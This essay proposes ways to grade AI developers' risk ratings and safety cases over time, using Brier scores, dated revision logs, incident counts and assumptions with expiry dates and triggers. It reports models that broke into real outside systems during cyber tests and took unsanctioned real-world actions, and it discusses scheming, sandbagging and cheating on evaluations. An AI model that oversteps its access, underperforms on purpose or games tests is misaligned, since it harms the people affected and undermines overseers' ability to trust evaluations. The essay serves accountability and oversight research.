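Ten years without a catastrophe would barely help a grader tell a "very low" risk rating from a "low" one. Suppose "very low" means a risk of 0.1% a year and "low" means 1%. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.999¹⁰ = 0.990 under the first rating and 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 under the second. A grader who initially considered the two ratings equally likely would be 52% confident in the lower one after the decade. The odds in its favour would reach 20 to 1 only after about 330 years without a catastrophe.

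She could learn faster from a catastrophe, which would favour the higher figure by 10 to 1, but the grade would then be of little use.

Sabotage is even harder to grade, because it may succeed without any visible catastrophe. In February, Anthropic's example of the harm it meant was a 50% proportional increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. If that likelihood started at 2%, successful sabotage would raise it to 3%. The event Anthropic was rating would have happened, but in 97 cases out of 100 no catastrophe would follow.

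Precautions can also make a correct warning look like a false alarm. Suppose a developer warns of a 2% yearly risk and then adds safeguards that cut it to 0.2%. The chance of ten years without an incident is then 98%, compared with 82% without the safeguards.

Something like this was already happening in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes to the company's security and training, a month after the company disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, stopped giving models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests after an incident of its own. Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. If such incidents become rare in 2027, these precautions may be the reason.

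A developer can make its risk rating easier to grade by giving two numbers, one for the risk with its planned safeguards and one for the risk without them. Incidents in normal use provide evidence about the first. Testers can estimate the second by switching the safeguards off in a sealed copy of the real environment and counting how often the model misbehaves, but the model may behave differently if it recognises the test.

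### Put numbers behind the words

Words such as "very low" are too vague to grade, and Anthropic doesn't always use them consistently. The February summary table rates three risks "very low", with or without the qualification "but not negligible", and one "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Just below the table, the company writes that "risks are low for each of our priority threat models", using "low" to include "very low". When the word appeared again in August, readers had to guess which sense applied.

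Publishing a range for each word would help. If "very low" covered yearly risks from 0.01% to 0.1% and "low" covered 0.1% to 1%, readers would at least know the order of magnitude. But a move from "very low" to "low" could still be a rise from 0.09% to 0.11% or from 0.01% to 1%, so the developer should also give its best estimate within the range. It must also say what period the estimate covers, and whether it is for the total risk or only what the company adds to the risk from other developers. Anthropic discusses both in words.

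A wide range of probabilities expresses uncertainty better than an adjective like "low". Both are guesses, though developers could rightly object that a single figure like 0.3% suggests precision nobody has. Numbers also let outsiders check the argument without waiting for an outcome. For example, Anthropic considers eight routes from misalignment to catastrophe. If it put the total risk at 0.1% and the routes didn't overlap, they would average 0.0125% each. A reviewer could ask whether the evidence on any single route is strong enough to support a number that small.

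The developer's numbers are mainly useful for finding contradictions, because a proper score would give the developer little incentive to report them honestly. To grade against outcomes, the grader needs events that happen more often.

### A trial run on the 2026 incidents

Precursors are smaller events that would be more common if the large risk were high. The break-ins by Claude models are a good example. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. According to the instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. The January incident with Claude Opus 4.6 became the fourth such incident.

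Suppose a developer had estimated in February a 5% chance that one of its models would enter a real outside system without permission before 15 July. The grade for that forecast would depend heavily on when someone calculated it.

| Date of grading | Known incidents in the period | Answer | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July | None | No | 0.0025 |
| 30 July | At least one | Yes | 0.9025 |

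Questions about precursors need a fixed delay between the end of the period and the grading, perhaps a year, because incidents can go unnoticed for months. According to a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, Anthropic's account at the time was that the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for roughly three months. Anthropic began to review its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. An incident from January was found later, about seven months after it happened. The grader should reopen the questions if more incidents come to light.

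Incident counts also depend on how thoroughly people search. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January case. A later search covered about 481 million. An automated first stage passed 9.2 million of those to Claude for review. The later search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. If a developer can lower its count by searching less, it has to state in its forecast how thorough the search will be.

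The forecast also has to define what counts as an opportunity for an incident. The three July incidents came from about 141,000 runs in which the model could have reached the internet, a rate of about 2 in 100,000. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%, according to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That rate is nearly 10,000 times as high. The tests differed in many ways, and the institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so neither rate is the "true" one. A developer that forecast only "few incidents" could choose whichever rate made it look better.

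These incidents may be only weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards and, in the four incidents Anthropic disclosed, had been misinformed about where they were. None of that closely resembles sabotaging safety research. But Anthropic itself concluded that the incidents revealed two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Either could matter in more important settings.

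The stronger evidence concerns detection. Anthropic argues in part that it would probably catch misbehaviour in time to limit the harm. But as thezvi points out, it failed for months to notice that models in its own tests had real internet access. The company's internal monitoring may be better than its checks on an outside partner's tests, and a grader can measure this. The developer could forecast what share of harmless imitations of misbehaviour its staff would find within a week, and testers could then plant them in its systems. A hundred cases a year would give a track record, although staff who know about the exercise may be more alert than usual.

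Developers can also name triggers in advance. For example, Anthropic could have promised in February to raise its misalignment rating by one step if a model broke into a real outside system, and to keep it there until an outside review was finished. The rating would then have been "low" by August, as it in fact was. But Anthropic had to decide after the fact, and the decision "was genuinely contested inside the company", according to a review of the draft that the company asked an instance of Mythos 5 to write. A trigger would have left less to argue about when the company had the most at stake.

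Anthropic writes in its policy that it can't yet be highly specific in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. That is reasonable for tests of ability, which new models quickly outgrow, but less so for incidents, because a break-in is easy to define before it happens. The developer should also name what would lower the rating again, such as a year of planted tests with at least 95% detected. Otherwise it can quietly lower the rating once people have stopped paying attention.

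### A log of every revision

All of this is easier to check if each revision is recorded with its date and causes. The table is a rough version of such a record for Anthropic's ratings, including the corrected weapons rating.

| Published | Rating | Models | Main causes of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage: "very low, but not completely negligible" | Claude Opus 4 | First entry |
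| February 2026 | Sabotage: "very low but not negligible" | Claude Opus 4.6 | New model |
| April 2026 | Overall risk from misalignment: "very low, but higher than for previous models" | Mythos Preview | New model |
| August 2026 | Misalignment: "low" | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | New models, new evidence and apparently a narrower definition |
| August 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons in February: "low", previously "very low" | As in February | New evidence |

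Only the last row clearly grades an earlier rating, because no other row gives a new rating for the same models in the same period. A full log would also give the date of the evidence. In the October 2025 report, for instance, Anthropic assessed the risk as of early summer, using evidence up to about 20 August. The log would also have an entry for September 2026, when the company reported the January incident, even if no rating changed then.

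The developer will sometimes choose a flattering explanation for a change in its rating. For example, it could attribute a rise to a new model rather than admit that it had overlooked something. An outside reviewer with access to the old evidence could check this by rating the old model again.

Anthropic already does some of this voluntarily. Its February policy commits it to a Risk Report every three to six months, it lists the dates of its policy versions, and it keeps old versions of its safety roadmap online. California law covers some of the rest. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in September 2025, requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and to publish and justify material changes within 30 days. If they redact a published document, they must keep the full version for five years. Developers that sign the European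 Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to update the risk report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and to record what changed. Those reports go to the EU's AI Office, so the public may never see the revisions.

These rules would give an official grader a reasonable archive, but they don't require a developer to rate last year's models again using this year's evidence. Without those new ratings, the grader couldn't tell a correction from a new forecast.

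## How can a safety case be held to account when it keeps being rewritten?

A risk rating is usually the conclusion of a longer argument, which a developer can rewrite without changing the rating. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer who wants to show that a system is safe needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. Careful authors also list their assumptions and the objections they know about.

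*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case for a model that is too weak to help much with cyberattacks. The table gives an example of each part.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure |
| Argument | If the model fails at suitable practice tasks, it would fail at the real thing |
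| Evidence | The model scores no higher than the apprentice baseline on a set of hacking exercises |
| Assumption | The exercises are a good guide to real attacks |
| Known objection | Testers under commercial pressure may choose exercises that the model does badly on |

The template treats new kinds of attack separately, because nobody can test a model on an attack that nobody has thought of. For these, the developer relies on monitoring, a procedure for revising the case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that the template gives evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of new attacks, but no argument connecting the two. Good monitoring doesn't by itself show that the claim is true.

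When a forecaster moves from 5% to 15%, both forecasts concern the same event, and a grader can score each once the outcome is known. A safety case has many more parts that can change, and most aren't numerical. Suppose a developer claims in January that its model can't help non-experts break into company networks. Testers then find that it can, and in April the developer claims only that the model can't help non-experts break into power stations. Both versions conclude that the cyber risk is acceptable, so a reader who compares only the conclusions sees no revision, even though the January claim has failed. A dated log of revisions would preserve that claim, but the grader also needs a rule for deciding when a claim has failed.

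### Putting a number on the argument

A developer could give each part of the case a probability and combine them. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on a claim that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. The claim depends on three smaller ones: the developer detects the attack within one day, updates the safety case within five, and takes the model offline within one. Together with the assumptions that connect these claims to their evidence and to the main claim, there are seven components. If they are independent,

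confidence in the claim = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

If each component is given an illustrative probability between 60% and 90%, confidence in the claim is 17%. To be 95% confident in the claim, the developer would have to be about 99.3% confident in every component, and these components are only a small part of a full case.

The method punishes thoroughness, because every uncertain claim that the developer adds lowers the total. The components also aren't independent, since the same staff and budget may support all three tasks. A second formula gives a minimum that holds even if the components depend on one another:

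confidence in the claim ≥ 1 − (sum of the doubts about the components)

The doubt about a component is 1 minus its probability. In the example the doubts add up to 1.5, so the formula guarantees nothing.

A grader can score some components of a safety case. A drill, for example, would show whether the developer can take a model offline within a day. But she can't score the overall confidence in the case, because no event will settle whether a risk was "acceptable".

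### Measurements that can prove a claim wrong

Makers of autonomous vehicles already have a tool for holding a changing safety case to account. The standard UL 4600, now in its 2023 edition (UL, 2023), prescribes the topics that a vehicle's safety case must address and uses safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) explains that each indicator has a threshold and belongs to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, even if it held before.

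Suppose a company claims that its cars notice pedestrians in time to stop. Its indicator could be that the cars brake late for fewer than 1 in 100,000 pedestrians. A rate of 3 in 100,000 would falsify the claim even if no car had hit anyone. Miles driven would not be an indicator, because no number of miles would contradict the claim.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why AI needs something similar. Engineers build an aircraft to a specification, so its safety case stays largely valid until the design changes. But AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model may not hear when that model changes. Lee and colleagues build on earlier proposals for "dynamic" safety cases, which connect claims to live measurements, and also suggest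 a registry of approved versions so that overseers can trace what changed.

Other proposals deal with record-keeping. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), monitors check assumptions against thresholds while an autonomous system runs. Engineers estimate in advance what each piece of evidence would cost to replace, and raise its version number when they replace it. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that AI tools may now select, summarise or produce the evidence, and recommends recording the events that would invalidate a case.

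Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro had a time limit but no such triggers. The company argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend), and said the argument would also cover "immediate successors" within four months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) object that DeepMind didn't tie this limit to anything measurable. Developers are also trying to improve some of the abilities the model was supposed to lack, such as awareness of its own situation, because these abilities make a model more useful. The review took six people about one day a week for three months. A similar review that began on the day of publication would finish one month before the case expired.

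A developer could instead work out the time limit from its safety margin:

months until expiry = doubling time × log₂(dangerous task length ÷ present task length)

Suppose a developer's best model can complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and the developer considers four-hour tasks dangerous. The margin is two doublings in task length. AISI reports that the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, and that the pace has increased. An argument based on this margin would cover new models for six months if the doubling time were three months, or for four months if it were two.

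Assumptions about other companies' models can expire just as quickly. In 2026, AISI found that leading models that anyone can download performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A developer that offers a dangerous model only to vetted customers can assume attackers will have nothing similar for about that long.

### How older industries review safety cases

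The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and regulations of 1992 require them for offshore oil and gas installations. Feakins and colleagues note that engineers in such industries are supposed to maintain a safety case from the start of a system's development until its decommissioning, while most AI safety cases justify a single decision to release a model. Nuclear operators typically also carry out a full review every ten years, and British offshore operators do so at least every five years.

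Those intervals would be far too long for AI. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models were completing apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and in 2025 began to complete expert-level tasks, which usually require more than ten years of experience.

Reviews also achieve little if nobody examines the substance. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's recent safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts from the official 2009 Nimrod Review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

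In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave looked back on the Nimrod review, which he had led. The safety case had left 40% of the risks open or not properly mitigated, including the fatal one. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, and very few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew it existed. Haddon-Cave complained more broadly that military safety cases sat on shelves and that auditors checked the process but ignored the content.

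The Haddon-Cave Review, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But the aircraft had a history of fuel leaks, which people had come to accept as normal. An indicator in the safety case for leaks near hot pipes could have falsified the safety claim before the fire. A grader could also have counted the unresolved risks on the day the officials signed.

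The British government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave (2009). He wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that authors would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them.

### An expiry date for every assumption

A developer can combine these ideas by giving each assumption an expiry date, a measurable trigger and a probability that it will hold until the next review. Suppose a developer publishes a cyber safety case on 1 January 2027 and will review it on 1 April. The case covers a small, cheap model that customers can use only through the developer's servers, because the developer can't honestly argue that one of today's leading models is too weak to help attackers. The developer claims that the small model won't raise a non-expert to apprentice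 level. The figures and results in the table are invented.

| Assumption | Expires | Trigger | Chance of surviving until 1 April | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers got the best out of the model | 1 April | An outside team gets it past the apprentice baseline with better tools or more computing power | 75% | Failed | 0.5625 |
| The exercises are a good guide to real attacks | 1 July | Non-experts using the model match apprentices on a realistic attack that the exercises don't cover | 90% | Survived | 0.0100 |
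| Staff would notice a new kind of attack within a day | 1 April | Staff find fewer than 95 of 100 planted imitations within a day | 80% | Survived | 0.0400 |
| The developer can take the model offline within a day | 1 July | An unannounced drill takes longer | 95% | Survived | 0.0025 |
| The model and its tools stay the same | 1 July | The developer updates the model or gives it a new tool | 90% | Survived | 0.0100 |

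An assumption fails if its trigger occurs. If it reaches its expiry date without failing, it and every claim that depends on it become unsupported until someone retests the assumption. Barrett and colleagues apply the same rule to unresolved objections. The failure in the first row is realistic, because AISI has found that models show more ability when testers give them more computing power.

The average Brier score is 0.125. If the developer's probabilities were correct, its expected score would be 0.115, so one failure out of five is weak evidence about its judgement. The developer still has to repair the argument or withdraw the model. It can reword its assumptions for the next period only after the grader has scored the old wording.

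The probabilities are already useful in January. If the assumptions were independent, there would be a 46% chance that all five survive, so the developer would be predicting that its case will probably need repair within three months. Even if they aren't independent, the chance is at least 30%, because the five chances of failure add up to 70%, and at most 75%, the figure for the weakest assumption. A developer that published this table could not consistently claim to be 90% sure that the whole case would survive.

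Each probability should be a forecast of the test result, which involves some luck. If staff really notice 96% of imitation attacks, they will notice fewer than 95 out of 100 about 21% of the time. A developer that is almost certain its monitoring is good enough should therefore put about 80% in the third row.

### Will developers choose easy assumptions?

Developers have an incentive to list assumptions that are almost sure to survive. If the developer in the example added twenty trivial assumptions, gave each a 99% chance of surviving, and all of them survived, its average Brier score would fall from 0.125 to 0.025.

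The grader can remove this advantage by asking an outside reviewer to forecast the same assumptions and adding up the differences between their scores. On a trivial assumption, both would say 99% and the difference would be zero. If the reviewer had said 60% in the first row, her score would have been 0.36, and the developer's would have been 0.20 worse.

Assumptions that the developer leaves out are harder to deal with. One solution is to score an essential assumption missing from the list as if the developer had given it a 100% chance of surviving, since the argument takes it for granted. If it fails, the developer gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. People will disagree about which assumptions are essential, so reviewers should write their own list before they see the developer's. The external reviewers of DeepMind's case showed that outsiders can find weak points this way. DeepMind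 had assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty software update disrupted 8.5 million computers without anyone needing to hide anything.

Fixed triggers could also make safety cases too rigid. Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal to turn safety arguments into hard standards, because the value of a safety case lies in fitting the argument to the system and its use. This is a good reason to let each developer propose its own triggers and replace them at every review, but not to let it change them between reviews, when it may already know which ones are about to be met.

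### What if assumptions fail together?

One discovery can invalidate several assumptions at once. For example, AISI found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber abilities, and a flaw in how testers detect cheating could undermine every score in a safety case.

Suppose a developer gives five assumptions a 90% chance each, and they all depend on the same testing method, which has a 10% chance of being flawed. The developer's probabilities are right, but one time in ten all five assumptions will fail and the developer's average Brier score will be 0.81. A grader who treated the failures as independent would expect this once in 100,000 reviews and would wrongly conclude that the developer had been reckless.

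The grader should therefore count each review as one result when judging the developer's record, so she will need years of quarterly reviews to say much about its skill. She can learn sooner how the assumptions are connected by asking for the probability that the whole case survives and for conditional forecasts, such as how likely the second assumption is to survive if the first fails. In this example, the developer should give the whole case a 90% chance of surviving, not the 59% it would get by multiplying the five probabilities.

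### What if a case fails harmlessly, or stands by luck?

The outside team in the example might show that the model can help attackers, even if no attacker ever uses it. The developer's claim that testers had brought out the model's full capabilities would then be false, and it would be a mistake for the developer to cite the lack of attacks as proof that it was right. People made a similar mistake when they assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

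A failed assumption doesn't show that the model is dangerous. The developer may have another good argument, such as that its safeguards block harmful requests. The grader should judge the conclusion separately from the argument, as METR did with Anthropic's rating. The grader should also require the developer to publish the new argument as a new case with its own assumptions.

Luck is a bigger problem when the tests are misleading. A model might deliberately do badly in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. No trigger would then go off, and the developer would get excellent scores. Goemans and colleagues suggest training the model on examples of solved tasks, which should bring out most hidden abilities, though they warn that poor examples could leave some undiscovered. If a later test shows that the model was hiding its abilities in January, the developer's old probabilities should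 keep their scores, because they were forecasts of the tests. But the grader should mark the January claim as false, and the developer shouldn't be allowed to rely on the same tests again.
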